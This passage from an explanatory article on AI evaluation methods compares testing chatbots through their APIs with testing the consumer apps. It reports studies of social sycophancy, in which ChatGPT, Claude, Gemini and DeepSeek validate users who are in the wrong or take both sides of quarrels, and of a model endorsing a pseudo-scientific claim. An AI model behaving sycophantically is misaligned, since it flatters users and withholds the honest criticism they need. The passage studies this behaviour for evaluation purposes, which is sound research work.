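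The reversal at the GPT-5 API endpoint also affects this comparison. In August 2025, the endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive on the same 14 openings, but in early October it showed far more positive than negative. If the app hadn't changed in the meantime, a comparison in August would have made the API look much more dangerous than the app, instead of slightly safer.

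### Other comparisons point in different directions

Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from four products to measure social sycophancy, the tendency to protect users' self-image when they deserve criticism. They used 1,000 forum posts whose writers other members had judged to be in the wrong, and 1,000 pairs of descriptions of the same quarrel, one from each side. An answer counted as sycophantic if it validated the writer, softened the criticism or accepted the writer's framing. A pair counted as sycophantic if the model took both sides.

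| Sycophantic results | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four products were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app because of the quarrels, where it took both sides in 82% of pairs through the API and 43% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that this may partly reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony. But the same Chinese company runs both the app and the API, so culture alone can't explain the difference.

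Not every answer that counted as sycophantic was bad, because some kindness to a person in distress is appropriate. Taking both sides of a quarrel is harder to defend, and the two large studies conflict on whether ChatGPT does it more often in the app or through the API. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 took both sides 24 points more often in the app. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 100 pairs from the same collection and found that it did so 3 points less often in the app. The 27-point gap is too large to be just chance. The teams used different accounts and may have worded their instructions differently, and the product may have changed between the tests. Even a careful comparison may therefore hold only for the accounts and weeks it covers.

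The results for health advice are more encouraging. Pu and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT, three times through the app and three times through the API. The medical content, such as the tests mentioned or whether the answer named an emergency department, differed only slightly between the two. The tone and format differed much more, and not consistently. With GPT-5.3, 76% of the app's answers asked the user for more information, compared with 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4, it was 52% in the app and 77% through the API, so a difference found in one version may not hold in the next.

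API tests are also a weak guide to which sources a consumer app cites. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* sent 117 real shopping questions to each app, and sent each question to the matching API within a third of a second of the app's answer. On average, only 12% of the websites cited by either ChatGPT's app or its API were cited by both. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. Some of that mismatch would occur even between answers obtained the same way. When Pu and colleagues repeated a health question through the same channel, the websites cited in two answers overlapped by only 39%, compared with 30% between app and API. Without such a baseline, researchers comparing sources would attribute ordinary variation to the API.

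An app can also change while the API stays the same, so a researcher who tests only the API would miss the change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but many of the website's answers scored zero.

### When a small test of the app is better

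A large API sample measures the API's behaviour precisely, but it can't reduce the difference between the API and the app. If the two differ by $b$, even an endless API test gives an estimate for the app that is wrong by $b$. A reviewer who runs $n$ independent trials in the app has no such error, only the chance variation described earlier. If the app's true rate is $p$, her standard error is smaller than the API's error when

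$$n>\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 took both sides of a quarrel 55.8% of the time in the app and 27.4% through the API. The gap is so large that a reviewer needs only four randomly chosen pairs in the app to estimate the app's rate better than any number of API trials would. Her estimate would still be very rough, but the API estimate would be 28 points too low. The average gap in accuracy is smaller, at 3.4 points, so with an app accuracy of about 85% she would need 111 questions to do better than the API.

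She can't know in advance how much the app's behaviour differs from the API's, so she can't use these figures to decide when to stop testing. But they show why she can learn more from a few dozen trials in the real product than from thousands through the API when the app's own instructions or filters strongly affect the behaviour, and less when the app and the API behave nearly the same.

Showing that the app and the API differ takes many more trials. By Miller's formula, described earlier, a reviewer would need to ask about 1,570 questions through each to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gap. At three minutes per question, the app questions alone would take her nearly 80 hours. She could detect Claude Haiku's gap with about 43 pairs through each. So if the app answers 17 of her 20 questions correctly (85%) and a benchmark reports 88% for the model, she has no reason to conclude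 that the app is worse.

Researchers can also combine the two methods by using the API to search thousands of prompts for a rare failure, then trying the worst prompts in the app to see whether users would encounter it. This won't find failures that exist only in the app, which is one reason to keep reading users' complaints.

### Programs that operate the app

Researchers can now automate some tests through the consumer app. Programs released by Wang and colleagues and by Klem and Peters open a chatbot's website in a real browser, select a model, enter a question, wait for the answer and save it. This lets researchers test the product that people use at some of the scale the API allows.

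Testing through the consumer app is still slow, even when a program sends the prompts. To avoid overloading the companies' servers, Wang and colleagues limited their program to 150 questions every three hours, and it paused for two hours whenever it hit a company's usage limit. At that speed, a single session would have to run nonstop for about six days to send one system's 7,290 prompts. Somebody also had to log in to each account by hand.

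Small details of a website can spoil the results. One of the apps turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so the researchers had their program type the text instead. If an answer hadn't appeared after 90 seconds, the program reloaded the page, and if an answer was still unfinished after ten minutes, it started again in a new chat. A page redesign can stop the program from working, and companies use bot detection to block automated visitors. Their terms of service may also forbid automation, even for research, so a newsroom should check with a lawyer before it begins.

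Automated tests through the app still have limits. ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering. When the shopping researchers asked, it named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they couldn't verify this. Automated tests also usually run with a fresh browser and no memory, so they miss the personalisation effects suggested by the experiment with 800 users' accounts.

Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health section for their 50 questions, but it didn't activate for eight that were about someone else's health. They noticed and left those eight out. A program that saved only the text of the answers could have counted them as tests of the health section.

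The companies could make much of this unnecessary by offering researchers an API that includes everything in the consumer product. OpenAI's "latest" endpoints were supposed to come close, but the results for GPT-4o suggest they didn't. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require such access for health products. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* notes that this brings obligations on independent audits and researchers' access to data. Data about past conversations would help show how common a problem is, but researchers would still need permission to put their own questions to the app.
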